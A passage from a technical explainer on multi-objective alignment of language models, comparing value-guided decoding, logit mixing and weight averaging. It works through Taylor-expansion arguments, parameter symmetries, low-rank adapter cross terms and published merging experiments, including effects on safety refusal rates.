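A cheaper method would be to apply an ordinary reward model to the unfinished response. Chittepu and colleagues compared this with value guidance on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts for testing safety. They guided Llama-3.2-3B with a combined score, helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness, using three token-level methods:

- ARGS scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained only on complete ones.
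- PARGS trains a reward model on unfinished responses, but assumes that the beginning of a preferred response is itself preferred.
- CD-Q uses a value model.

CD-Q did best of the three methods when GPT-4o-mini rated the answers. Separate reward and cost models scored CD-Q as the most harmless, but scored all three methods as less helpful than the model they started from. The reward and cost models' scores probably measure the trade-off better, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness largely rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models). Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own version of CD-Q, so a better implementation might improve its results.

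The best method that didn't retrain the model was best-of-N, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It avoids the token-level problem because it scores only complete responses. Safe-RLHF, which does retrain the model, had the best trade-off overall.

*LLMdoctor* identifies another problem with learning token rewards from preferences between complete responses. Training must divide one score among all the tokens, so "and" or "the" can receive a high reward merely for appearing in a preferred response. *LLMdoctor* instead compares the probabilities that one model gives each token under a prompt for good answers and a prompt for bad ones. It rewards only the tokens whose probabilities clearly differ, and trains a small guiding model that also estimates the value of unfinished responses. In its experiments, this method did better than earlier token-level methods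 and DPO.

### Why separate value models don't simply add up

A developer who wants adjustable coefficients would prefer to train one value model per objective and add their weighted outputs, as Mudgal and colleagues do. Because each model's value is an average, the weighted sum of the values is exactly the value of the weighted reward. This sum still has the flaw described above, because it assumes that the reference model will finish the response.

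The corrected values V\* don't have that flaw, but their weighted sum isn't always the correct value for the weighted reward. In the A/B example, V\*(A) is 3.33 for each reward, because each model could produce its own best continuation. The weighted sum is also 3.33, but the correct value for the weighted reward is 2, since no continuation of A satisfies both objectives. Using 3.33 in the formula gives B a probability of 30 per cent, the same as token-level mixing does. The results match because each optimal model's next-token probabilities are the reference model's probabilities reweighted by the optimal model's V\*, so adding these values is the same operation as mixing the logits.

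Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in simulated control tasks in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*. They call it compositional optimism, because using the sum means assuming that the best results on both tasks are achievable together. They prove that subtracting a correction based on how much the two policies will disagree in future recovers the exact optimum. In the A/B example, the correction for A is −log O(A), or 1.33, which reduces 3.33 to 2.

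The correction has to be learned as a function of the coefficients, and it becomes much harder to estimate with more than two tasks. It also can't be calculated from the separate values. Suppose that after A, each reward is equally likely to be 4 or 0. If the same continuation scores 4 on both rewards, the correct value for A is 3.33, but if each continuation scores 4 on only one, it is 2. The separate value models would give the same outputs in both cases, even if they predicted each reward's full distribution. A value model trained on the weighted reward avoids this problem, but it needs more training for each new set of coefficients unless it takes the coefficients as input.

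### Averaged weights inherit the error

Weight interpolation has all the same problems when it works by approximating token-level mixing. In the clearest case, from Shi and colleagues, the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, which turns the network's internal state into logits. Averaging their parameters then gives exactly the same logits as mixing their outputs. In the A/B example, such a merged model would also choose B 30 per cent of the time.

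If the specialists differ in earlier layers, the averaged model also differs from token-level mixing. This difference could offset the token-level error by chance, but the method doesn't ensure that it will. On the Zephyr-7B chat models, Liu and colleagues tried a version of DeRa that averages parameters instead of logits, and it scored worse on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

Averaging parameters also removes the information needed for some of the repairs. With separate models, beam search and sequential Monte Carlo can detect disagreement from the sums of the mixed probabilities before rescaling. A merged model outputs only one set of probabilities, which already sum to one. Beam search on the merged model in the A/B example would therefore return AC or AD, each with probability 0.35, ahead of B with 0.30.

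## Why does averaging weights approximate averaging outputs?

A small change to a network's parameters changes its outputs almost in proportion, so each output follows nearly a straight line between two nearby models. The model halfway between them, whose parameters are the average of theirs, therefore produces nearly the average of their outputs. The error shrinks with the square of the distance between the models. This approximation doesn't establish how well the merged model performs, and a merged model can perform well without reproducing the averaged outputs.

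### When the match is exact

As in Shi and colleagues' example, the match is exact, at any distance, when the models differ only in the final linear layer. That layer multiplies a list of numbers h, which is the same in both models, by a matrix W. Write α for the second model's coefficient and 1 − α for the first model's. Then

[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁]h = (1 − α)W₀h + αW₁h

The left side gives the merged model's logits, and the right side is logit mixing.

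Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) made this point about image classifiers in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They interpolated between the weights of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, and those of a copy fine-tuned for a classification task. They also proved that averaging weights is equivalent to averaging outputs whenever the outputs are a linear function of the parameters along the line between the two models. In theory, very wide networks are nearly linear in this way during training, but they report that the two kinds of average differ in practice.

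Fine-tuning earlier layers breaks the match between averaging weights and averaging outputs for two reasons. The changes pass through nonlinear functions before reaching the logits. Also, when several layers change, the network multiplies their changed parameters together, so the outputs don't vary linearly with the weights even if the network has no nonlinear functions.

### Why the gap is second order

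The smallest network with this second kind of curvature has two layers with one parameter each, a and b. For an input of 1, it outputs f = ab. Equally averaging a model with parameters (1 + d, 1 + d) and another with (1, 1) gives a merged model with parameters (1 + d/2, 1 + d/2).

| d | Outputs of the two models | Mean output | Merged output | Gap | Gap as a share of the difference between the models |
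|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 and 1 | 1.105 | 1.1025 | 0.0025 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 4 and 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 121 and 1 | 61 | 36 | 25 | 20.8% |

The two models' outputs differ by 2d + d², while the merged model's output differs from their mean by only d²/4. When d falls from 1 to 0.1, the difference between the two models' outputs shrinks by a factor of about 14, and the merged output's distance from the mean shrinks by a factor of 100.

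A low-rank adapter is a product of two small matrices, so even within a single layer, averaging each matrix separately across adapters gives a different result from averaging the products.

The general argument uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there. Let z(θ) be the logit of one token, δ = θ₁ − θ₀ the difference between the models' parameters, and θ(α) = θ₀ + αδ the merged model. Let g be the list of the logit's first derivatives at the merged model, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

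z(θ₀) ≈ z(θ(α)) − α · gᵀδ + (α²/2) · δᵀHδ

z(θ₁) ≈ z(θ(α)) + (1 − α) · gᵀδ + ((1 − α)²/2) · δᵀHδ

Here gᵀδ is the slope of the logit along the line from one model to the other, and δᵀHδ is its curvature along that line. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the two models' logits differ by about gᵀδ, which is proportional to the distance between the models' weights.

To get the mixed logit, multiply the first equation by 1 − α and the second by α, and add them. The slope terms are −α(1 − α)gᵀδ and +α(1 − α)gᵀδ, so they cancel. The curvature terms add up to α(1 − α)/2 times δᵀHδ, which leaves

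merged logit − mixed logit ≈ −(α(1 − α)/2) · δᵀHδ

For f = ab with δ = (d, d), the curvature δᵀHδ is 2d². At α = 0.5 the formula gives −2d²/8, or −d²/4, which matches the table. The factor α(1 − α)/2 is 0.125 for a 50:50 mixture and 0.105 for 70:30. It falls to zero at α = 0 and α = 1, where the merged model is one of the originals.

Since only differences between logits matter, the gap changes the probabilities only if the curvature differs between tokens.

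The approximation treats the curvature as constant along the line between the two models. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) derive an exact version, in which the gap is a weighted sum of the curvature at every point on that line. The weights form a triangle that peaks at the merged model and falls to zero at the two original models. The triangle's area, α(1 − α)/2, gives the factor in the approximation. Curvature near the merged model therefore affects the gap much more than curvature near either original model.

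For averaging weights to approximate averaging outputs, the distance between the models' parameters, weighted by curvature, must be small. Similar outputs aren't enough. For example, in a network that outputs the product of its two weights, a and b, the models (2, 1) and (1, 2) both output 2. Averaging their outputs therefore gives 2, but averaging their weights gives the model (1.5, 1.5), which outputs 2.25.

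The argument applies to any smooth output, including both probabilities and logits, so it doesn't show whether the merged model is closer to averaging probabilities or to mixing logits. When the models are close enough, the two methods give nearly the same result. But in the first wasps' nest example, averaging probabilities gave "Before" 29 per cent and mixing logits gave it 56 per cent. No merged model could be close to both, so when specialists disagree this much, the approximation must fail for at least one method.

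### From snapshots of one run to separate runs

*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin et al., 2018) used this argument to explain stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights of snapshots of a network taken during a single training run. Each snapshot's weights differ from the average by Δᵢ. These differences sum to zero, so the slope terms cancel as they do for two models. The snapshots' outputs differ from each other to first order in Δ, but the averaged network's output differs from their mean only to second order.

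In a test on a 164-layer image classifier with 100 classes, the class probabilities of consecutive snapshots differed by 0.126 on average, measured as the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities. The averaged network's probabilities differed from the ensemble's by 0.079. The averaged network and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.26 per cent of test images, while consecutive snapshots agreed on at most 87.33 per cent.

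The averaged network is closer to the ensemble than consecutive snapshots are to each other, as the theory predicts, but 0.079 is still 63 per cent of 0.126. The comparison may also overstate how well the averaged network does, because an ensemble lies in the middle of its members, so any member is closer to it than to another member. If the snapshots were scattered independently around the ensemble, each would be about 0.126/√2, or 0.09, from it, which is hardly further than the averaged network. Snapshots from different parts of the run probably differ more than consecutive ones, though, which would put a single snapshot further from the ensemble and make the averaged network look better. The agreement on labels is more convincing evidence that averaging weights approximates averaging outputs.

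Snapshots from one run are close together by design. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to separate fine-tuning runs with different settings. Its Lemma 1 states that the averaged model's outputs equal the ensemble's up to an error of order Δ², where Δ is the largest distance from any model to the average. The same holds for the loss on each example.

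The lemma lets them carry over a standard result about ensembles. For squared error and M models from comparable runs, the expected error of the averaged model is

bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + an error of order Δ²

Bias is the error the runs share on average, variance is how much a single run's predictions scatter, and covariance is how much different runs' predictions vary together. Averaging helps most when the runs make different mistakes, because their covariance is low. But runs whose predictions differ more also tend to have weights that are further apart, which increases the last term. Separate runs are therefore worth averaging only if their predictions differ while their weights stay close.

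### Which has the lower loss?

The Taylor argument gives the size of the gap but doesn't show which method is more accurate. In "Model soups", Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained model many times with different settings and averaged the results, calling the average a soup. For two models, they derived this approximation for the difference in loss:

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) · ( −d²L_soup/dα² + κ² · E[Var(Δz)] )

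The loss L is the negative log-probability of the correct label, averaged over test examples. If the difference is negative, the soup is better. The number κ rescales the logits so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy.

The term d²L_soup/dα² is the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models. If the loss forms a bowl, with lower values in the middle than at the ends, the term is positive and favours the soup.

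The other term measures how much the two models disagree. Δz is the difference between their logits for each label, and the variance is taken over labels drawn from the soup's probabilities. The term can't be negative, so it always favours the ensemble. It is small if the models nearly agree or if the soup is confident. Suppose there are two labels, and the second model's logit is 1 higher for one and 1 lower for the other. If the soup gives each label 50 per cent, the variance is 1, and at α = 0.5 with κ = 1 the term adds 0.125 to the soup's relative loss. If the soup gives one of the labels 99 per cent, the variance is 0.04 and the term adds 0.005.

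The derivation explains why both terms are needed. With κ = 1, the curvature of the loss on one example is approximately

d²L/dα² ≈ (slope of the loss in the logits) · δᵀHδ + Var(Δz)

The product on the right is the effect of curved logits, which makes the soup differ from the ensemble. The variance is present even if the logits are straight, because the log-probability loss is a convex function of the logits. Subtracting the variance from the total curvature leaves only the effect of the curved logits.

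If the logits are exactly linear, the two terms in the formula cancel, and the soup and the ensemble have the same loss, as they must. The soup does better only when the loss between the two models dips more than their disagreement alone would make it dip. If the loss is flat between two models that disagree, then by the formula, the ensemble does better, because its loss dips in the middle.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The pairs differed in learning rate (the size of each training step), image augmentation or random seed, and some paired a fine-tuned model with the original. They varied α in steps of 0.1 and also tested on five sets of unusual images. The predicted differences correlated strongly with the true differences in both loss and error rate, and usually had the right sign. Setting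 κ = 1 made the error-rate predictions much worse.

These results leave out the models trained with the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, which end up far from the starting model. This is reasonable because the approximation assumes the models are close, but it means the test supports the formula only where it was already expected to work. The formula is also limited to loss measured against a correct label. A reward for helpfulness scores complete responses and has no correct next token, so the formula doesn't apply directly to aligned language models.

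### Good performance and matching outputs

A shared basin containing the original models can explain why the merged model performs well, but not why it computes nearly what the ensemble computes. That requires near-linearity, meaning that the outputs change almost in a straight line along the path between the models.

Two specialists can share a loss basin without the model's outputs changing nearly linearly between them. For example, a merged model could behave almost exactly like the first specialist until α reaches 0.5, then switch rapidly to behaving like the second. If the specialists had equal loss, the loss could stay the same all along the line between their weights. But an ensemble's outputs would change gradually, so at α = 0.3 the two methods would give quite different outputs.

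A loss reduces all of a model's outputs to one number, so different outputs can have the same loss. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) point out in *Flat oceans* that under squared error, outputs can move around a sphere centred on the correct answers without changing the loss. Even if a network starts by fitting its data perfectly, the loss rises only with the square of the change in outputs, so a change of 0.01 adds 0.0001.

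Lanzillotta and Hofmann also looked for this in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied partly trained networks, finished training the two copies on differently ordered data, and tested points on the straight line between the copies' weights. Loss stayed low along the line for most of the 31 pairs, but rose much more between independently trained networks. On test images, however, the outputs of the copies could vary visibly along the line even where loss and error were stable. The networks were small and they describe the study as preliminary, but it is direct evidence that a shared basin doesn't guarantee matching outputs.

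Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, prove that the converse holds under certain conditions. If two models have equal loss, the loss is convex in the outputs, and merging averages the outputs exactly, then no model on the line between their weights has a higher loss than they do. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) makes the related point that if a model's gradients don't change during training, the trained models share a basin. But expected reward isn't convex in the logits, so even the converse isn't guaranteed for alignment.

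Lemma 1 in "Diverse Weight Averaging" requires the models' weights to be close. Ramé and colleagues relax this for their method and require only that the models share a basin, arguing that closeness mainly serves to keep the merged model's error from exploding. They take the similar accuracy of averaged weights and averaged predictions as evidence that the approximation still holds. This result supports the method, but it doesn't show that the outputs are similar, because two equally accurate classifiers can make mistakes on different images.

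When weights are interpolated for alignment, a shared basin is enough for the merged model to earn good rewards, which may be all the user needs. But a shared basin doesn't ensure that the merged model's outputs match those of the logit mixture. Without that match, the proof that logit mixing is optimal for a weighted sum of rewards doesn't carry over to the merged model.

### How nearly linear are fine-tuned models?

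Zhou and colleagues tested near-linearity for models fine-tuned from one starting point on different tasks. They compared the merged model's features, the numbers inside the network at each layer, with the average of the two models' features. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was consistently close to 1. The two original models' features were clearly less similar to each other. The merged and averaged features were also close in length. This held even for tasks on which the models didn't share a basin, which can happen because a model tuned for one task may do badly on another. *SyMerge* (2024) found comparably high cosine similarity for an image model fine-tuned on eight tasks, with α from 0.1 to 0.9.

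But cosine similarity can be high even when the error is substantial. Suppose merging should change a model's features from (100, 0) to (100, 10) but changes them to (100, 5) instead. Half the intended change is missing, yet the cosine similarity between the intended and actual features is 0.999.

In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) set a harder test by looking only at the change in outputs. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP on six image tasks, then used the slope of one model's logits to forecast how they would change when part of another model's update was added. When they added 20 per cent of the update, the forecast and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When they fully merged all six models, using five merging methods, the similarity fell to between 0.67 and 0.79, and the accuracy forecasts were off by 3.5 to 11.8 percentage points. Using slopes at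 two points along the way raised the similarity to at least 0.96.

If curvature is constant, a linear forecast of a 50:50 merge from one of the two models is off by δᵀHδ/8, the same size as the gap between the merged model and the ensemble. The experiment therefore measures the same kind of curvature, although its merges were more complicated. Its results suggest that curvature is negligible for small weight changes but not over the full distance between fine-tuned models.

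The slope also depends heavily on where it is measured. At the pre-trained model, its forecast had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the actual change, even when just 20 per cent of the update was added. Most of the shift in the slope happened within the first 50 steps of fine-tuning, when the parameters had covered only a fifth of their eventual distance. In smaller tests on language models with low-rank adapters, the slope at the pre-trained model was more informative, but still worse than the slope at the fine-tuned one.

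*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models don't necessarily stay near-linear during fine-tuning either, but that developers can keep them near-linear by adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values.

The KL penalty used in alignment limits changes in the outputs rather than in the parameters. Two models can have similar outputs but different parameters, as in the (2, 1) and (1, 2) example. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found large regions of parameter space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay almost constant. In one small network, parameters could typically move about 300 times further within these regions than in random directions before the outputs changed noticeably. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that two models' parameters are close. Averaging can still work when they are far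 apart, though, because moving in a straight line within such a region adds no curvature on that dataset.

### From classifiers to aligned language models

The Taylor argument holds for any smooth network, but the proofs and tests in the work on stochastic weight averaging, "Model soups" and "Diverse Weight Averaging" concern classifiers trained towards one objective, such as labelling images correctly. The models being averaged differ in training settings or random seed but are all trained to give the same answers. The experiments on different tasks come closer to alignment, but each input still has a correct label for its task. Helpfulness and harmlessness training can push the same model towards opposite answers to the same prompt, which may well involve more curvature. If the models' weights are too far apart, averaging them can produce a model that works no better than an untrained network.

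A classifier gives one answer per input, while a language model feeds each token it generates back in as input. Izmailov and colleagues' classifiers agreed on 95.26 per cent of labels. If a merged model and an ensemble chose the same most probable token at that rate, and disagreements were independent, they would write the same first 20 tokens only 38 per cent of the time. Real agreement could be higher because many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. The two responses might also be equally good after they diverge, but only comparing their rewards can establish that.

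## When do averaged weights and mixed outputs diverge?

Averaged weights and mixed outputs diverge when the models are far apart in parameter space. High learning rates and long training push them apart. Models can also behave identically but have parameters that cancel when averaged. Mixing outputs avoids these problems because it never combines parameters. In some cases, no average of the specialists' parameters gives the best model for a weighted reward. But mixing outputs isn't always better when the two methods diverge. Averaged image classifiers often do better than ensembles on unfamiliar kinds of images.

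### High learning rates and long training

The Taylor argument holds only for nearby models, and the learning rate strongly affects how far fine-tuning moves a model. In "Model soups", Wortsman and colleagues compared averages and ensembles of random pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models. Both methods were most accurate at moderate learning rates. At low rates their accuracy was similar, and at high rates the ensemble beat the average. A developer averaging models trained at a high rate would gain more from lowering it to a moderate rate than from switching to an ensemble.

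However, averaging improved accuracy more when the directions of the two models' updates differed more. Ramé and colleagues found in "Diverse Weight Averaging" that the gain also grew as the models' mistakes differed more, as long as the training settings varied only mildly. With extreme settings, the averaged model could do worse than the individual models.

With classifiers, one can leave out models that make the average less accurate. Averaging the weights of all 72 CLIP models from one hyperparameter search gave 79.97 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, below the best single model's 80.38. Wortsman and colleagues also built an average by adding models one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images didn't fall. This kept five models and reached 81.03 per cent. In alignment there is often only one model per objective, so a developer who dropped the harmlessness model because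 it averaged badly would lose that objective.

Long training can have a similar effect to a high learning rate. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained separate expert adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They saved each expert at points ranging from a quarter to five times the number of steps that minimised its validation loss. The loss barrier between experts, which is the highest loss on the line between them minus the average loss at its ends, grew with training but stayed below 0.35. A plain average of the five experts nevertheless lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy by the end of training. For the largest model, the averaged model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 25.5 per cent at the validation optimum to 6 per cent.

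Dilution, as well as distance, explains the low refusal rates. A plain average of five experts applies only a fifth of the safety expert's update, and logit mixing with equal coefficients would dilute it too. A model merged with TIES, which removes each expert's smallest changes and averages only those that agree in sign, still refused 64 per cent of the harmful requests after the longest training. Kozodoi and colleagues showed that averaging got worse, but they didn't test output ensembles, so their results don't show that mixing outputs would have avoided the decline.

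*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. As the experts train for longer, the merged model's error on the training data falls, but the bound on its extra error on new data grows in proportion to the number of training steps and to the square of the learning rate. Merged performance should therefore rise and then fall. Experiments with thousands of image classifiers on 20 tasks followed this pattern.

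### The same behaviour with different parameters

In the two-parameter network f = ab, the models (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output 1. Mixing their outputs gives 1, but averaging their parameters gives (0, 0), which outputs 0. With coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, the merged model is (0.4, 0.4) and outputs 0.16. Better training can't remove this gap, because the two models' outputs are already identical.

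Language models contain the same symmetry. In an attention layer, one matrix, Q, turns each token's internal representation into a query, and another, K, turns it into a key. The product of a query and a key determines how much one token draws on another. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves every product unchanged.

Shi and colleagues used this to break weight interpolation. They trained two T5-Large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, and found that weight interpolation and MOD performed comparably. They then reversed the signs of Q and K in the last two layers of one model. This didn't change the model's outputs, so it made no difference to MOD, but the averaged models became noticeably worse. If the two models' matrices were identical apart from their signs, a 70:30 average would shrink the products of Q and K to 16 per cent of their normal size, and a 50:50 average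 to zero.

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to reverse whole matrices, because it usually changes parameters only slightly. Averaging is riskier when models start from different parameters. For example, the fifth unit in a layer of one network may do the same job as the ninth unit in another, so averaging the networks blends units that do unrelated jobs. Li and colleagues describe methods that look for matching units and align the networks before averaging them.

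*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a common pre-trained model helps because models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are closer together, which gives a tighter guarantee on the merged model's loss. Sharing random starting values isn't always enough. Wortsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Frankle and colleagues, who trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random values but with the data in different orders. The averaged networks did no better than guessing. When the pairs also shared the early part of training, averaging didn't reduce accuracy. Helpfulness and harmlessness models usually share all of pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, which makes them much safer to average.

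### Cross terms in low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter adds a matrix product, BA, to a frozen matrix. To combine two adapters, a developer can average the products:

w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

Or the developer can average the factors and then multiply them:

(w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) = w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ + w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last part contains the cross terms. They multiply one model's B by the other model's A, a combination that neither training run used. The difference between the two results simplifies to

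average of factors − average of products = −w₁w₂(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The error is zero if the adapters have the same A or the same B. In the usual setup, B starts at zero and A starts at random values. If both runs start from the same random A, then A₁ − A₂ and B₁ − B₂ are both small early in training, and their product is smaller still. But if each run starts from a different random A, A₁ − A₂ is large from the beginning. A 50:50 average of the factors then applies a quarter of each specialist's change instead of half, and adds cross terms of roughly the same size. A shared starting point should therefore include the adapters' initial random values as well as the frozen model.

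Adapters also have the sign symmetry described above. The pairs (B, A) and (−B, −A) make the same change to the model, but averaging their factors gives zero.

Averaging the products avoids both problems. The result can have twice the rank of the original adapters, so it may not fit into an adapter of the same size, but one can add it directly to the frozen matrix. The average is then exact within each layer, though not across the whole network.

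### When no average is the best model

Weight interpolation could reach the optimum for every preference if the best model for any weighted reward could always be made by averaging the specialists' weights. Shi and colleagues call this Hypothesis 1, and their Theorem 2 proves that it can fail. The theorem covers the KL penalty, every penalty that isn't a barrier function, and other barrier functions that meet a technical condition. The hypothesis can fail even when the developer is free to choose any non-negative averaging coefficients λ that sum to one, including ones that differ from the user's preference coefficients w.

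The example that proves the KL case has three possible responses and three rewards. Each reward gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the other two. The reference model assigns equal probability to all three responses, and β is 1. The ideal specialist for each reward therefore has a logit of 1 for the rewarded response and 0 for the other two.

The network has two layers, and each specialist uses a different hidden unit. A specialist's parameters are 1 for its own unit in both layers and 0 everywhere else. Averaging the specialists gives unit i a parameter of λᵢ in each layer. The network multiplies these two parameters, so the merged logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

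Suppose the user's preference coefficients are (0, 1/3, 2/3). The best model then has logits t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for any number t, since only the differences between logits matter. To match them, the averaging coefficients would have to be √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). These sum to at least 1.39, but averaging coefficients must sum to 1, so no weight average matches the best model. Logit mixing gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which are the best model's logits at t = 0.

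| Response | Reference model | Best model, same as logit mixing | Averaged parameters, with λ = w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 23.0% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 32.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 44.8% | 42.4% |

The averaged model scores close to the best model even in the example that proves averaging can't be optimal. After the KL penalty is subtracted, the reference model scores 0.333, the averaged model 0.365 and the best model 0.370, so averaging achieves 87 per cent of the possible improvement.

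Theorem 2 proves only that weight interpolation misses the optimum for some networks, rewards and preferences. It doesn't estimate how often this happens or how much reward is lost. The failure also depends on which parameters encode the specialists' behaviour. If every specialist had 1 for all three parameters in the first layer and differed only in the second, the merged logits would be λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. Setting λ = w would then give exactly the best model, even though the specialists' outputs and rewards are the same as before.

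The theorem rules out a general proof that weight interpolation is optimal, so any proof would need assumptions about the network or its training. Shi and colleagues add that even when some average is optimal, finding its coefficients may be complicated, so using the user's preferences as the coefficients can give a worse result.

### Accuracy, calibration and robustness

Averaging weights and mixing outputs have different strengths, even when both work well. Wortsman and colleagues tested classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on five sets of images that differ from them, such as sketches. ViT-G is a much larger image model than CLIP.

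| Models combined | Test images | Averaged weights | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CLIP models | ImageNet | 79.97% | 81.19% |
| All CLIP models | Shifted | 51.45% | 50.77% |
| Selected CLIP models | ImageNet | 81.03% | 81.90% |
| Selected CLIP models | Shifted | 50.75% | 49.44% |
| Selected ViT-G models | ImageNet | 90.94% | 90.93% |
| Selected ViT-G models | Shifted | 85.02% | 84.33% |

For CLIP, ensembling outputs was about one point better on ImageNet, while averaging weights was about one point better on the shifted images. For ViT-G, the two methods tied on ImageNet, but averaging weights was again better on the shifted images.

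Ensembles also improved calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 models that differed only in their random seed, averaging the weights didn't bring the same improvement. This is probably because mixing outputs lowers confidence when the models disagree, and an averaged model has no separate predictions to compare.

The advantage of averaging on unfamiliar images is less consistent in "Diverse Weight Averaging". On one dataset, Ramé and colleagues trained models on clip art, product pictures and photographs, then tested them on art. Averages were slightly but consistently more accurate than ensembles. Across five datasets, the result depended on the final layer's starting values. When these were random, an ensemble of 20 models scored 67.1 per cent and the model made by averaging their weights scored 66.8. When the final layer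 was trained first, which keeps the models closer together during the rest of fine-tuning, the ensemble scored 67.2 and the average 67.6. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that averaging works better when models are close.

Neither method corrects an error that all the models share. If the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards both favour long answers, for example, combining the specialists won't remove that preference.

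In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and other colleagues compared the two methods for reward models. When they swapped some preference labels in the training data, ensembles memorised more wrong labels, while averaged reward models were more robust. They argue that averaging tends to keep what separate training runs learn in common, and that runs are less likely to share a memorised mistake than a generally useful pattern.

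These experiments all combine models trained for the same goal. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) instead compared weight averaging with output ensembles on four specialist versions of a 421-million-parameter model that chooses an answer from a list. Each specialist learned one extra skill: coping with renamed options, sorting requests to a human resources department, resisting instructions inserted into the text, or handling long inputs. Averaging the specialists' weights kept 52 per cent of their gains (95 per cent interval 38 to 64). Six output ensembles kept between 26 and 54 per cent, depending on how they combined the predictions.

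Only the ensemble that used the most confident model's answer matched the weight average. This makes sense because only one of the four models has each skill, so the other three can outweigh it when an ensemble averages predictions. But the ranking isn't secure, because replacing one specialist with a copy trained from a different random seed changed the weight average's result by up to 8 percentage points. Training one model on all the data worked much better than either method and exceeded the specialists' own gains.

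### Language models trained for different goals

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, found that specialist language models can become too different to average well. They trained separate mathematics and code experts from Qwen3-4B-Base and averaged their weights in different proportions. As the code expert's share rose, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85 per cent to below 50. No averaged model matched both the mathematics expert at mathematics and the code expert at code.

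They then merged a model that reasons at length with one that answers directly, hoping that the prompt would determine which style the merged model used. Instead, it used the style of whichever expert had the larger coefficient, regardless of the prompt. At one setting, the merged Qwen model's responses also became abnormally long.

Averaging parameters may not have caused all of these failures. The code expert alone scored only 54 per cent on the mathematics test, so giving it a large share of an output mixture could also reduce accuracy. Each style expert was trained on only one style, so neither learned to switch styles on request, and mixing their outputs might not give the mixture that ability either. Kim and colleagues didn't compare their merged models with output ensembles. The stronger evidence for drift is the substantial drop in accuracy along the line between the weights of experts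 that performed well.

Their remedy is to give each model some practice on the other objectives. A mathematics model, for example, trains on 70 per cent mathematics and 30 per cent code. The full method, Mixture-Trained Merging, repeats three steps:

1. Train one model per objective from a common starting model. The first round uses only that objective's data.
2. Merge the models with many different coefficients and test each result.
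3. Use the merged model with the best average score as the next starting model. For each objective, use the merge that does best on it without falling below a set score on the others to choose the next data mixture.

Restarting from a merged model stops the specialists from drifting apart over many rounds. With both Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B, the method had the highest average score across mathematics, code and instruction following, using 70 to 75 per cent of the ordinary experts' training budget. But the models no longer train independently, because each round depends on data and test results for every objective.

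Averaging can work well even when the specialists come from different alignment methods. In *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter Polish model using DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs, while ORPO learns from pairs without a reference model. As they changed the averaging coefficients, the merged models' scores often moved almost linearly between those of the original models.

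Proactivity was an exception. Motyka and colleagues had another language model judge whether each response was at least as good as a human-written one. In 50:50 merges, the share of responses that passed on proactivity was 20 percentage points below the average of the two original models for DPO with ORPO, 22 points below for DPO with KTO, and 7 points above for ORPO with KTO. Safety hardly changed in any merge. The results are averages over three training runs but are based on only 181 test prompts, so the smaller differences may be noise.

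The same experiments show that a few parameters can ruin a merge. Motyka and colleagues tried spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two models' updates instead of a straight line. It produced unusable models until the team used ordinary averaging for the normalisation parameters, which control the scale of signals inside the network.

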